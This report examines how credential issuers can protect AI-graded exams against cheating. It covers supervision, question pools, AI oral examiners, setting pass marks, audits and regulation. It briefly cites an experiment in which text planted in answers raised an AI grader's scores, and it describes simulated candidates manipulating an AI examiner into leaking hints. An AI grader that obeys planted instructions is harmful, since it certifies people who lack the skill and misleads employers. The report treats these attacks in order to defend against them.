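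Serrano then moved the final to a supervised room, with a three-hour limit. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports an average of 48.6, and 19 of the 59 students who took the exam failed. Only two of the 59 came within 10% of their midterm score, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*. The best student got 95 on both exams. Of the other 27 students, who had dropped the course or did not turn up, 22 (81%) had a perfect midterm, compared with 31% of those who took the final.

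This is strong evidence of widespread cheating, but the fall from 96 to 48.6 doesn't measure how much ChatGPT added to the scores. The final was a different exam, and students had unlimited time for the midterm, as *No! You're saying students cheat?* notes. The final's average was far below what earlier classes had scored on supervised midterms, so losing the chatbot can't be the whole explanation. The final may have been harder, and students who had relied on ChatGPT may have learned less. The class was also about three times its usual size, and Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams attracted people.

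A large drop in grades doesn't prove that a particular student cheated. Brown's administrators told Serrano to report each case individually, which he called "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. He voided the midterm for everyone instead. An issuer that finds the same pattern could cancel the sitting and offer everyone a supervised one, without deciding who cheated.

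Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. He used syllabuses from just before ChatGPT's release to measure how much writing and coding each of 319 courses required, then compared how their grades changed. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses that required more of this work. If students had simply learned more, or if better students had moved into those courses, grades should have risen whether a course relied on homework or in-class exams. Grades rose more where homework counted for more, which fits students using chatbots to do it. Chirikov had no separate measure of skill, though, so this explanation is inferred from the pattern of grades.

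### Judging which assessments are exposed

In April 2026, Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England, published *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, a document advising organizations that award qualifications. It creates no new rules, but it lists features that make an assessment more or less vulnerable to AI malpractice. These features concern the task (who sets it, how specific it is, what the candidate produces and how long it takes), the delivery (supervision, devices and consistency between test centres) and the context (the stakes, the assessment's weight in the qualification and how people in the field normally use AI).

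Suppose the complaints exam let candidates write their two letters at home over a weekend. A chatbot could easily write the letters, nobody would supervise the work, and the letters would decide the whole result. Complaint handlers who use a chatbot every day may see nothing wrong with using one here. The exam's only safeguard would be that the issuer writes the claim files itself, and candidates could get around that by pasting the files into a chatbot.

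Some of these features can either discourage or encourage cheating. A task tied to a particular data set is harder for a chatbot to answer well, but it may encourage other kinds of malpractice. High stakes tempt people to cheat, but when the stakes are very low, they may think using AI doesn't matter, even when the rules forbid it.

Ofqual also wants awarding bodies to look for side effects. Cutting off the internet protects a research task but stops candidates from showing how they search. Moderators who spend their time looking for AI use may do the rest of their job less well. If no effective and proportionate measure exists, the awarding body may have to remove or replace the assessment, which is probably the right choice for the weekend letters.

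Ofqual gives no weights or cut-offs, so two careful issuers could reach different conclusions about the same exam. At little expense, an issuer can also have the newest chatbots take the exam under the conditions candidates would have. If they pass without help from anyone who knows the subject, the issuer can treat the exam as exposed, even if it seems safe by Ofqual's list.

### Supervised rooms and remote supervision

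A supervised room is the most direct defence against live help, and universities are returning to it. Gioino reports that Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to put supervisors in every exam room from July, ending 133 years of unsupervised exams. Serrano has given up take-home exams for good, and homework will no longer count towards his students' grades.

Supervised exams require rooms and staff. Challen and Zilles, who built the chat-based exam at Illinois, ran one version on locked-down computers in a supervised setting and point out that many universities already have such facilities. A small issuer would have to rent seats, and candidates would have to travel to them.

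Supervisors can also miss devices. Svrluga describes calculators with cameras and generative AI, and eyeglasses that can supply answers without a professor noticing. Paper exams remove the internet-connected computer but not the glasses. Supervision also doesn't stop a candidate from memorizing a template beforehand, and Pearson's template problem arose in a formal, timed test.

Time limits and missing materials can also change what an exam measures. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos, who ran an AI/ML product management course at New York University's Stern School of Business, argue in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) that open-ended questions about a student's own project don't work in a timed exam without materials. This is less of a problem for the complaints exam, because the issuer can give candidates the claim file and the policy.

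Remote supervision means monitoring candidates by webcam while they take the exam at home. The NYU students took an oral exam this way at any time they chose within nine days, and they praised the flexible scheduling most. They had to record themselves on video and audio, partly to deter outside help. But a webcam pointed at a candidate's face doesn't show a second screen beside the laptop, and if nobody watches the recordings, they deter only candidates who think somebody might. Remote supervision suits exams that carry little weight or that have a second, better protected part.

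### Large pools of changing questions

A question pool protects against leaked and memorized answers. Suppose the complaints exam draws two claim files from a pool of 40, and a candidate has memorized model letters for ten of them. She has a 44% chance of getting at least one file she knows, but only a 6% chance of knowing both.

Drawing each candidate's two files at random from a pool of 40 protects the exam only briefly. If 200 people take the exam and 20 of them tell a training firm which files they had, the firm can expect to learn about 26 of the 40. The issuer therefore has to keep replacing files, and each new one needs a checked decision and some evidence that it is about as hard as the others. A pool also does nothing against a chatbot in the room, which can answer an unfamiliar file as easily as a familiar one.

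The draw has to be random, and language models are bad at choosing randomly. In autumn 2025, Ipeirotis and Rizakos gave their AI examiner a list of eight case studies and told it to pick one at random. In the first week it chose the same case, about the property company Zillow, in six of seven exams. After they removed that case, it chose one on predictive policing in 14 of 22. An early candidate could have told later ones what to prepare. The following term, a short program drew the case using a random number. All eight cases came up among 37 students, and the most common one came up eight times.

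### Follow-up questions on the candidate's own answer

Ipeirotis and Rizakos started examining students orally because many students in their class handed in thoughtful project analyses but couldn't explain a single decision from their own work. Follow-up questions can expose this gap. In the complaints exam, an examiner might ask why a candidate relied on one exclusion clause and not another, or whether her decision would change if the thief had found the door unlocked. A candidate who worked out the decision can usually answer, while one who pasted it immediately needs help again.

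Challen and Zilles do this in typed form with two AI agents. An evaluator sees the rubric and reference answers, tracks the candidate's progress, and advises an interviewer on what to ask next. The candidate talks only to the interviewer, which never receives the rubric, so pressing it for answers should yield nothing.

The scoring also depends on how much help the candidate needed. A student who explains the Turing test's setup after a general prompt, such as "describe its structure", meets the criterion. A student who names the participants only when the interviewer asks who takes part meets it partially. Repeating what the interviewer has already revealed earns no credit.

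The system evaluated 41 attempts by eleven students on an AI literacy course, none of which counted towards a grade. The median conversation lasted 19 to 30 minutes, depending on the assignment, and the median cost was $0.27. When a different model, Claude Fable 5, regraded 40 of the transcripts, it gave the same grade in only 35% of cases and a grade within one level on the four-level scale in 80%.

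The disagreement came mostly from the grading method. GPT-5.2, which had graded the live conversations, also matched its earlier grades only about a third of the time when it reread whole transcripts. The two rereadings agreed exactly with each other 65% of the time. Challen and Zilles then graded ten transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on six, so there is no firm human standard to measure the models against. They plan to use the live grades only to steer the conversation and to base the official grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

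Typed follow-ups also need supervision, because a student at home can relay each question to another chatbot and copy back the reply. One of the rereading models detected a student's shift from casual messages to polished answers, but a more careful student could have kept a consistent style.

### Oral exams run and scored by AI

In NYU's oral exam, an AI examiner questioned each student about the course project and then about a case study. The exam lasted 22 minutes on average in the first term and 30 in the second. Three models from different companies (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) scored the transcript on five criteria, each from 0 to 4. Each model then read the other two models' scores and reasons and could revise its own, and Claude combined the results into a final grade.

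| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Grading cost per exam | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Exact agreement of all three models, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| Exact agreement after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, before discussion | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, after discussion | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

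Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.80. The figures from after the discussion exceed that threshold, but by then the models had read one another's scores. Two human examiners who confer before marking also agree more, and they can agree on a mistake. The figures from before the discussion are therefore the ones to compare with independent graders, and they are below 0.80.

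In an informal human check, the instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. After reading the evidence behind the stricter models' lower scores, the instructor accepted most of them. The instructor may have missed something that the models caught, or may have been swayed by three detailed written arguments. Ipeirotis and Rizakos want experts to regrade the exams blind to settle the question.

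The cost is easier to establish. The researchers' monthly subscription covered the students' speaking time, so they paid little per exam beyond the grading cost in the table. For usage above what a subscription covers, they estimate about $3.40 per 30-minute exam, including the voice service. At that rate, examining 10,000 complaints candidates would cost $34,000, compared with roughly $250,000 for two human graders per exam at $25 an hour. Neither figure includes a supervised room. The researchers took four to eight hours to write a new exam and its rubric.

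### How candidates can game an AI examiner

An AI examiner gives candidates something new to manipulate, because its responses depend on what they do. Challen and Zilles's simulated cheaters included ones that demanded the answers and then paraphrased them, confidently invented facts, kept changing the subject, or used emotional manipulation. They had to revise the system until it handled them all.

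Hints give candidates a less obvious way to fake skill. According to Fortune (2026), the NYU examiner gives clues when a student stumbles, so a candidate may gain by seeming stuck. The Illinois system was meant to prevent this by keeping answers from the interviewer, but it leaked them. The evaluator included terms from the reference answer in its guidance, and the interviewer then used them in its questions, so the simulated student who volunteered nothing got the top grade. A second reading of the whole conversation gave the same student the second-lowest grade because it showed who had introduced each idea.

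Talking longer doesn't seem to raise scores, at least at NYU. The shortest exam of the autumn term, at nine minutes, received the highest score, and the longest, at 41 minutes, received one of the lowest. Longer exams tended to receive slightly lower scores in both terms. Neither trial included a real, determined cheat with money or a visa at stake.

### Records of the writing process and live tasks

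A process record, such as the keystroke logs that Hao recommends, shows how a text was written. Logs are easy to collect once candidates write in the issuer's software. A log can show that a candidate pasted in a 300-word letter all at once, or that a candidate drafted a decision, went back to the policy and reversed the decision. But someone can read a chatbot's letter from a phone and type it in slowly, adding a few corrections. Logs also look odd for honest people who dictate or who write in another program first. They are more useful for clearing a candidate flagged by an AI-text detector than for proving that the candidate cheated.

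In a live practical task, a candidate performs the skill in front of an examiner. In the complaints exam, the candidate could take a phone call from an actor playing an angry policyholder. Ofqual considers live performances, demonstrations and physical objects harder to produce with AI than essays, images or code, at least for now.

The evidence for this is indirect. Chirikov repeated his analysis using the share of oral presentations in a course instead of writing and coding, and found no effect on grades. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) reports that grades also stayed flat in sculpture and laboratory courses. These findings show that chatbots did not inflate those grades, but not that the grades measured skill well. Live tasks are also expensive, because someone has to provide the equipment, play the customer and watch. An issuer can usually afford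 only a few tasks per candidate, and a result based on two phone calls depends heavily on which two calls were chosen. An AI-played customer would be cheaper, but would have the same problems as the AI examiner.

### Tasks that allow AI

Where people use AI at work, the exam can allow it and grade what the candidate adds. Ofqual accepts this if using AI is part of what the exam is meant to measure, the rules specify how candidates may use it and should acknowledge it, and the parts meant to show unaided skill stay protected from it.

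The usual way of scoring fails when candidates can use a chatbot. If the chatbot's letter earns 75 and the pass mark is 70, everyone who submits that letter passes. The issuer needs a score that measures how much a candidate improves on the machine's work. For example, it could give every candidate the same machine-written letter containing eight factual statements about the policy, three of them false. A candidate would gain a point for each false statement she corrects and lose one for each true statement she changes. Leaving the letter alone earns zero and changing everything earns −2, so only someone who reads the policy can expect to score above zero.

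This works until a model can find the false statements too. In Svrluga's report, engineering professor Laurent Lessard says AI could complete a semester-long college course in about two hours. The issuer therefore has to test the newest models on the task before each sitting and withdraw any version they can pass unaided. If no version lasts long, people may no longer be adding much to that part of the job, and the issuer should stop certifying that they do. A short supervised section without AI would still show whether the candidate understands the policy.

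### Access, disability and privacy

Each of these conditions makes the exam harder for some candidates for reasons unrelated to the skill, which Messick would count as irrelevant difficulty. A distant test centre shuts out people who can't travel or take a day off. Remote supervision requires a webcam, a good connection and a private room.

Candidates react differently to oral exams. Some NYU students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than ordinary exams. An international student said the difficulty was sometimes explaining ideas in English under pressure rather than the material itself. If the complaints certificate concerns written letters, a spoken exam would penalize that student for lacking a skill the job may not require. A typed conversation in a supervised room would be fairer, and it would also suit candidates who are deaf or who stammer.

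The examiner's behaviour can also cause problems. In the autumn exams, 31% of the AI's question turns asked several questions at once, which is hard on anyone working in a second language. Telling the model to stop wasn't enough, but software that checked each turn and asked for a simpler version cut the share to 11%. The examiner also treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call and interrupted students while they were thinking. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't fix this, so the next version will wait 30. In the second term, 53% of survey respondents still preferred written exams, though the share preferring an AI oral exam rose from 13% to 25%. Some thought adaptive questioning was unfair because no two students got the same exam.

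Recording an exam intrudes on candidates' privacy, and they can't easily refuse. NYU students could keep their data out of the research, but the course required them to record themselves. An issuer that records faces, voices or keystrokes should say beforehand who may look at the recordings and when it will delete them, and offer a test centre to people who don't want a camera in their home.

### Comparing the formats

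The formats work best together because each has a weakness that another covers. A sensible first version of the complaints exam would take place in a supervised room, use two claim files that a program draws from a changing pool, and include ten minutes of typed questions about the candidate's own letters.

| Format | Makes harder | Still open to | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Live chatbot help | Hidden devices, memorized text | Rooms, staff, travel | Brown's scores halved, but on a different exam; grades rose more in Texas courses with more homework |
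| Remote supervision | Casual help | Second screens, smart glasses | Privacy, equipment at home | In use at NYU, without a comparison group |
| Changing question pool | Leaked and memorized answers | Live chatbot help | Writing and checking new questions | NYU's cases spread out once a program drew them |
| Typed follow-up questions | Handing in work the candidate can't explain | Relaying questions to a chatbot, if unsupervised | About $0.27 per attempt, plus a seat | 41 attempts; live and later grades matched exactly 35% of the time |
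| Spoken exam run by AI | Handing in work the candidate can't explain | Fishing for hints, live help at home | About $3.40 for 30 minutes, plus stress for candidates | 73 students; models agreed well only after discussion |
| Record of the writing process | Pasting in a finished text | Retyping a chatbot's text | Privacy | Hao's recommendation |
| Live practical task | Submitting work made elsewhere | Chance, when candidates do only a few tasks | Examiners and equipment | Indirect, from flat grades in practical courses |
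| Task that allows AI | Nothing, since AI help is legitimate | A newer model doing the whole task | Retesting with each new model | Ofqual's advice |

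## Setting the pass rule, human review and audits

Even a supervised exam with follow-up questions will pass some people who lack the skill. Suppose 1,000 people take the complaints exam and 600 are competent. If the grader passes 90% of the competent candidates and 10% of the rest, 580 people pass, 40 of whom lack the skill. An employer who hires a certificate holder has a 93% chance (540 ÷ 580) of getting someone who can do the job.

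Now suppose half of the other 400 candidates game the test, and 70% of those pass. That makes 140 false passes, and 10% of the 200 who don't game it add another 20. Of the 700 total passes, 540 are earned, or 77%. The grader still gives the right result on 90% of honest answers, so checking its accuracy on honest answers would show no change.

| Share of the 400 who game the test | Earned passes | False passes | Share of passes earned |
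|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| A quarter | 540 | 100 | 84% |
| Half | 540 | 160 | 77% |
| All | 540 | 280 | 66% |

The issuer would see one change, since the pass rate rises from 58% to 70%. But better teaching could do that too.

### Where the pass mark comes from

Setting a pass mark requires someone to judge what barely competent work looks like. For exams with many short questions, a common approach is the Angoff method, named after the ETS psychologist William Angoff. Experts picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. Adding up the chances gives the pass mark.

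The complaints exam has only two letters, so judging whole performances makes more sense. The issuer could ask five experienced complaint handlers to read 100 candidates' letters without seeing the marks, and sort the candidates into ready, not ready and borderline. If the AI grader's median mark for the borderline group is 70, that becomes the pass mark. The letters should come from supervised sittings, because if chatbots had polished some of them, the borderline group's marks might be five too high, and honest candidates would face a pass mark of 75.

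Raising the pass mark works badly against gaming. If marks within each group of candidates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five, moving the pass mark from 70 to 73 cuts false passes from 160 to 100 but also fails 89 more competent people. The share of passes that are earned rises only from 77% to 82%.

Sometimes the issuer doesn't set the pass mark. Pearson lets each university choose its own minimum score, typically between 51 and 60 for an undergraduate degree, and add separate minimums for individual skills. One of Pearson's example score reports shows 81 overall but 64 for writing, a gap that a university would miss if it looked only at the overall score.

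### Rechecking the mark when the grader changes

A pass mark is valid only for the grader whose marks were used to set it. In the ETS test of GPT-4o that FutureEd describes, the model's average score was 2.8 on a six-point scale, while the human graders' was 3.7. The humans gave 732 of the 13,121 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave only three, so a credential that required a 6 would have lost almost all its passes by switching graders. Adding 0.9 to every GPT-4o score would fix the average but would not recover those top essays. The researchers gave the model no scored examples, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

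After every model update, the issuer needs to find the mark on the new scale that is equivalent to 70 on the old one. ETS uses a method called equipercentile linking to solve a related problem on its TOEFL test, where some versions are slightly harder than others. To apply it to a new grader, the issuer would have both graders score the same 300 archived letters. If 45% of the letters fall below 70 with the old grader and 45% fall below 66 with the new one, the new pass mark is 66.

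This keeps the number of passes the same but not necessarily the people who pass, so experts should read the letters whose result changes. The graders must also score the same letters. If an issuer instead matched this year's candidates to last year's, it would mistake a rise in scores caused by gaming for an easier exam and raise the pass mark, making it harder for honest candidates to pass.

New questions can cause the same trouble. In 2024, New Hampshire went back to human grading for its state writing test because nobody had yet trained the scoring software on the new questions, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

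### Dividing the work between people and software

An issuer can have people read every answer, only flagged answers, only answers near the pass mark, or a random sample. Large testing programmes use all four of these approaches, and Pearson and ETS have chosen different ones.

Pearson's experts review the content, structure and range of language of every PTE essay. People also score recordings that the software can't score reliably, such as quiet or unclear ones. ETS relies more on software for the TOEFL. Since January 2026, its AI engine has scored the speaking and writing answers, and human ratings are used to train and check it, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025). The FAQ gives no sampling rate. According to another ETS document, quoted in TOEFL Resources' *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring*, AI does most of the scoring and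 people review a sample. Previously, a person and a machine both scored every answer.

The effect of an e-rater error on a GRE essay result depends on how ETS combines the e-rater score with the human one. Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions-advice company, says ETS averages the two scores when they are close. If so, an e-rater score half a point too high would add a quarter of a point to the result. Under the older check-score rule it would add nothing, because the human score stood. ETS doesn't publish its current rule, and a company that sells coaching is a weak source for it.

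In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million written answers on Texas's reading and language tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. About a tenth of answers went to people at random, and others went because they looked unusual or because the automated scoring engine gave its own score a low confidence rating. The human graders didn't see the engine's score, and theirs was final. Partway through, the contractor retrained the engine on the random sample and rescored everything.

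The engine's scores agreed poorly with human scores on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that this kind of routing finds answers the software can't score. It's less promising against gaming, because a memorized essay may look just like the strong essays the engine was trained on, and the engine will then score it with high confidence.

New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, uses software to help mark a pass/fail literacy standard and concentrates human marking near the pass mark, where people check many of the results. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* quotes an independent review that found 84.5% of the software's total scores were within one point of the human score, with a kappa of 0.872. About one in six scores therefore differed by at least two points, so it makes sense to have people check results near the pass mark. These checks do little against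 a trick that lifts an answer far above the pass mark. In the Michigan State experiment, planted commands raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores by an average of 43% of the scale, which would move a letter from 45 to 88.

The figures below show the effect of each choice in the complaints example. They start from the 700 passes, 160 of them false, and use the same spread of marks as before. They assume that human readers reject 80% of the false passes they read and 5% of the earned ones, and that a detector flags half of the gamed passes and 1% of the others.

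| Passes that people read | Number read | False passes left | Competent candidates rejected | Share of passes earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 160 | 0 | 77% |
| A random tenth | 70 | 147 | 3 | 78% |
| Marks from 70 to 75 | 268 | 85 | 9 | 86% |
| Flagged answers | 76 | 104 | 0 | 84% |
| Every pass | 700 | 32 | 27 | 94% |

Flags remove false passes with by far the least work while the detector works, but candidates change tactics and detection falls, as Pearson found with templates. The result for marks from 70 to 75 depends on the gaming being mild, since it adds only about nine marks here. Reading every pass restores the certificate's original quality but takes 700 readings. A second reader should check each rejected letter, because 27 competent people would lose their certificates on a single reading.

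The random tenth barely improves the certificate. Its use is to tell the issuer how many false passes the other methods have missed.

### How many passes to audit

The size of an audit can be calculated with the same arithmetic as for Pearson's 51 essays without a false alarm. If 2% of passes are false, a random sample of 149 passes has a 0.98¹⁴⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of including no false ones. Reviewing 149 passes therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the reviewer recognizes it.

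That condition is demanding. If reviewers catch only half of the false passes they read, a 2% false-pass rate looks like 1%, and the audit has to be twice as large.

| False passes among all passes | Reviews needed if reviewers catch every one | Reviews needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the size of the programme. An issuer with 700 passes would need about 134 reviews, and one with 70,000 would need 149. A small issuer therefore pays far more per candidate for the same assurance.

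After finding one false pass, the issuer still knows little about how common they are. In the example, where 23% of passes are false, 149 error-free reviews would find about 34 false passes, and the issuer could estimate the true share at roughly 16% to 30%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but measuring a 2% rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 reviews.

The issuer can estimate how much its reviewers catch by mixing in letters it knows are bad, such as some with planted text and some written by a chatbot. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20, the audit needs about 250 reviews to be likely to find a problem that affects 2% of letters. Reviewers will probably do worst on letters written by someone else, because a good letter looks the same whoever wrote it. To catch those, the audit has to involve the candidate, for example through ten minutes of supervised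 questions about her letters. The exam rules should mention this from the start, because few credential holders will volunteer for it afterwards.

### The Massachusetts error

In 2025, software gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the MCAS, the Massachusetts state school test. An elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't match their essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of them. One was off by one point and another by two. The third had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

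The state gives schools time to report problems with preliminary results before the scores become final, and the teacher's report arrived in that period. The testing contractor, Cognia, then looked for other affected essays, found them in 145 districts and rescored them. The state blamed a temporary technical issue.

Massachusetts already had a human check. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, software gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8 and people rescore 10% of them, while every grade 10 essay gets one score from software and one from a person. A random tenth of 750,000 essays would contain about 140 of the faulty ones. The state's account doesn't explain why the check didn't reveal the problem first. Perhaps the people running it were watching average agreement, which 140 bad scores among 75,000 would hardly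 change. An audit should therefore flag every large gap between a human and an AI score, such as a zero against a six, for a person to examine.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that a 10% human share may be too small for high-stakes results. More human scoring would have helped the pupils whose essays it covered. But the fault was discovered because someone who knew the pupils' writing could see both the essays and the scores, whereas candidates for most credentials see only a total score.

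Pearson gives candidates less information. Someone who doubts a PTE result can pay for a human rescore, but Pearson, citing test security, doesn't explain why a score changed or show how graders judged each answer. A candidate may then appeal against the rescore, but the appeal only checks that Pearson followed its own procedure, and nobody rereads the answers. Each attempt allows one rescore, which can lower the score, so a candidate who has narrowly passed and suspects an error has good reason not to request one.

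The complaints issuer could do better at little cost. After it retires the claim files, it could return each candidate's letters with the marks for each criterion, give her two weeks to object, and have a person reread the letters without seeing the first mark. If it upholds an objection, it should look for other letters with the same grading error, as happened in Massachusetts.

However, a candidate will appeal a zero she didn't deserve, but nobody appeals a pass. Vigilance like the Lowell teacher's finds competent people who failed, so the issuer has to look for false passes itself.

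### Checking holders at work

The strongest check is to assess certificate holders' work on the job. A few months after the exam, the issuer could ask employers for recent complaint decisions by a random sample of 100 holders and have experts judge them without seeing the exam marks. If the experts judged competence accurately, this would estimate the share of competent holders to within about eight percentage points, enough to tell 93% from 77%.

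Some credentials include something similar. British doctors have to revalidate with the General Medical Council every five years, using evidence from their practice that includes feedback from patients and colleagues. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of the international standard for bodies that certify people (ISO/IEC 17024), defines "surveillance" as periodic monitoring of a certified person's performance while the certificate is valid. But the draft describes surveillance only as something that certification "can include", which suggests that a body could be accredited without doing it.

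Follow-up is distorted because employers don't hire certificate holders at random and may dismiss the worst ones before the issuer calls. Holders also learn on the job, so someone who bluffed through the exam may be competent a year later. Checking early reduces the effects of dismissals and learning. Customer files are confidential, and employers have little reason to share them unless the issuer makes access a condition of recognizing the certificate.

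A cheaper audit uses records employers already keep. If credential holders with high exam marks make fewer errors at work than those with low marks, the marks reflect ability to do the job. If that relationship weakens from one year's candidates to the next, the exam has probably started to reward something else.

### What happens when a signal becomes cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) made a comparison of this kind for written job applications, using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and workers apply with a price and a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click data to estimate how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

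Before language models spread, a worker whose proposal was one standard deviation better tailored had the same advantage as one who had bid $26 less, on a platform where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring, because better-tailored proposals took more effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models arrived, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

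In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, a signal separates able people from less able people only if the able ones can send it with less effort. Able programmers used to need less effort than weak ones to write a good proposal, so they sent better proposals. When a chatbot can write a good proposal for anyone, a good proposal carries no information about the sender's ability.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market from the older data and simulated it without any proposals. Workers in the top fifth of ability got 19% fewer jobs, and those in the bottom fifth got 14% more. Able workers tended to charge more, and once employers couldn't judge ability, cheaper bids won. Wages fell by 5%. Employers were almost as well off as before, because lower pay made up for weaker workers.

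The 19% comes from a simulation of a market in which proposals carry no information, and it covers one-off coding jobs where a worker's visible record, including platform reputation, was a poor guide to ability. The observed changes in hiring are firmer evidence. An AI-graded certificate loses its value more gradually, with the share of passes that were earned falling from 93% to 77% in the example, and an employer can often check a holder in other ways. But the simulation does suggest that the loss would fall on the 540 competent holders, whose certificates would be worth less. Employers who could pay everyone a bit less might have little reason to complain to the issuer.

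Employers may also rely more on certificates when job applications take little effort to produce. That would raise the stakes of the exam and, by Campbell's law, the pressure to game it.

### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 17024

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and robust. The organization that uses it must keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it. An issuer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into an exam grader would probably count as the developer.

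These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

A university exam clearly falls under the Act, but the complaints certificate may not, because a private certifier may not be a training institution. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* discusses the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A private issuer should read those guidelines before assuming it is exempt. The Act also covers AI systems used in recruitment, so employers need to consider separately whether it applies to them.

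ISO/IEC 17024 binds only organizations that want accreditation, though some regulators and buyers require it. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), published in March, adds requirements for AI. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), requires a body that uses AI in any part of certification to monitor it continuously, validate its results with subject experts, provide human oversight, and show that its use is valid, reliable and fair. The 2025 draft that defines surveillance also bars the body from delegating the decision to certify. The standard supports most of the checks described here but doesn't specify an audit size.

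The final draft requires the body to tell candidates about any AI they communicate or interact with, and to get their acknowledgement. This clearly covers an AI examiner that asks questions. It's less clear that the requirement covers a grader the candidate never interacts with, though an issuer loses nothing by disclosing both.

The draft also treats offering both training and certification as a threat to impartiality. A body that does both has to show that the two are independent, and it can't require candidates to take its own course when an equivalent one exists. These rules would apply to a company that trains people to use its own chatbot and then certifies them.

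Accredited bodies have about three years to adapt. The accreditor IAS sets the end of the transition at 27 March 2029 in its *ISO/IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026). According to Melconian's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026), the American accreditor ANAB wants a signed self-assessment by 1 October 2027 and has a final deadline of 31 March 2029. Melconian, whose company sells AI services to certifiers, points out that monitoring records take months to accumulate, so a body that starts its audits the week before an assessment will have none to show the assessor.
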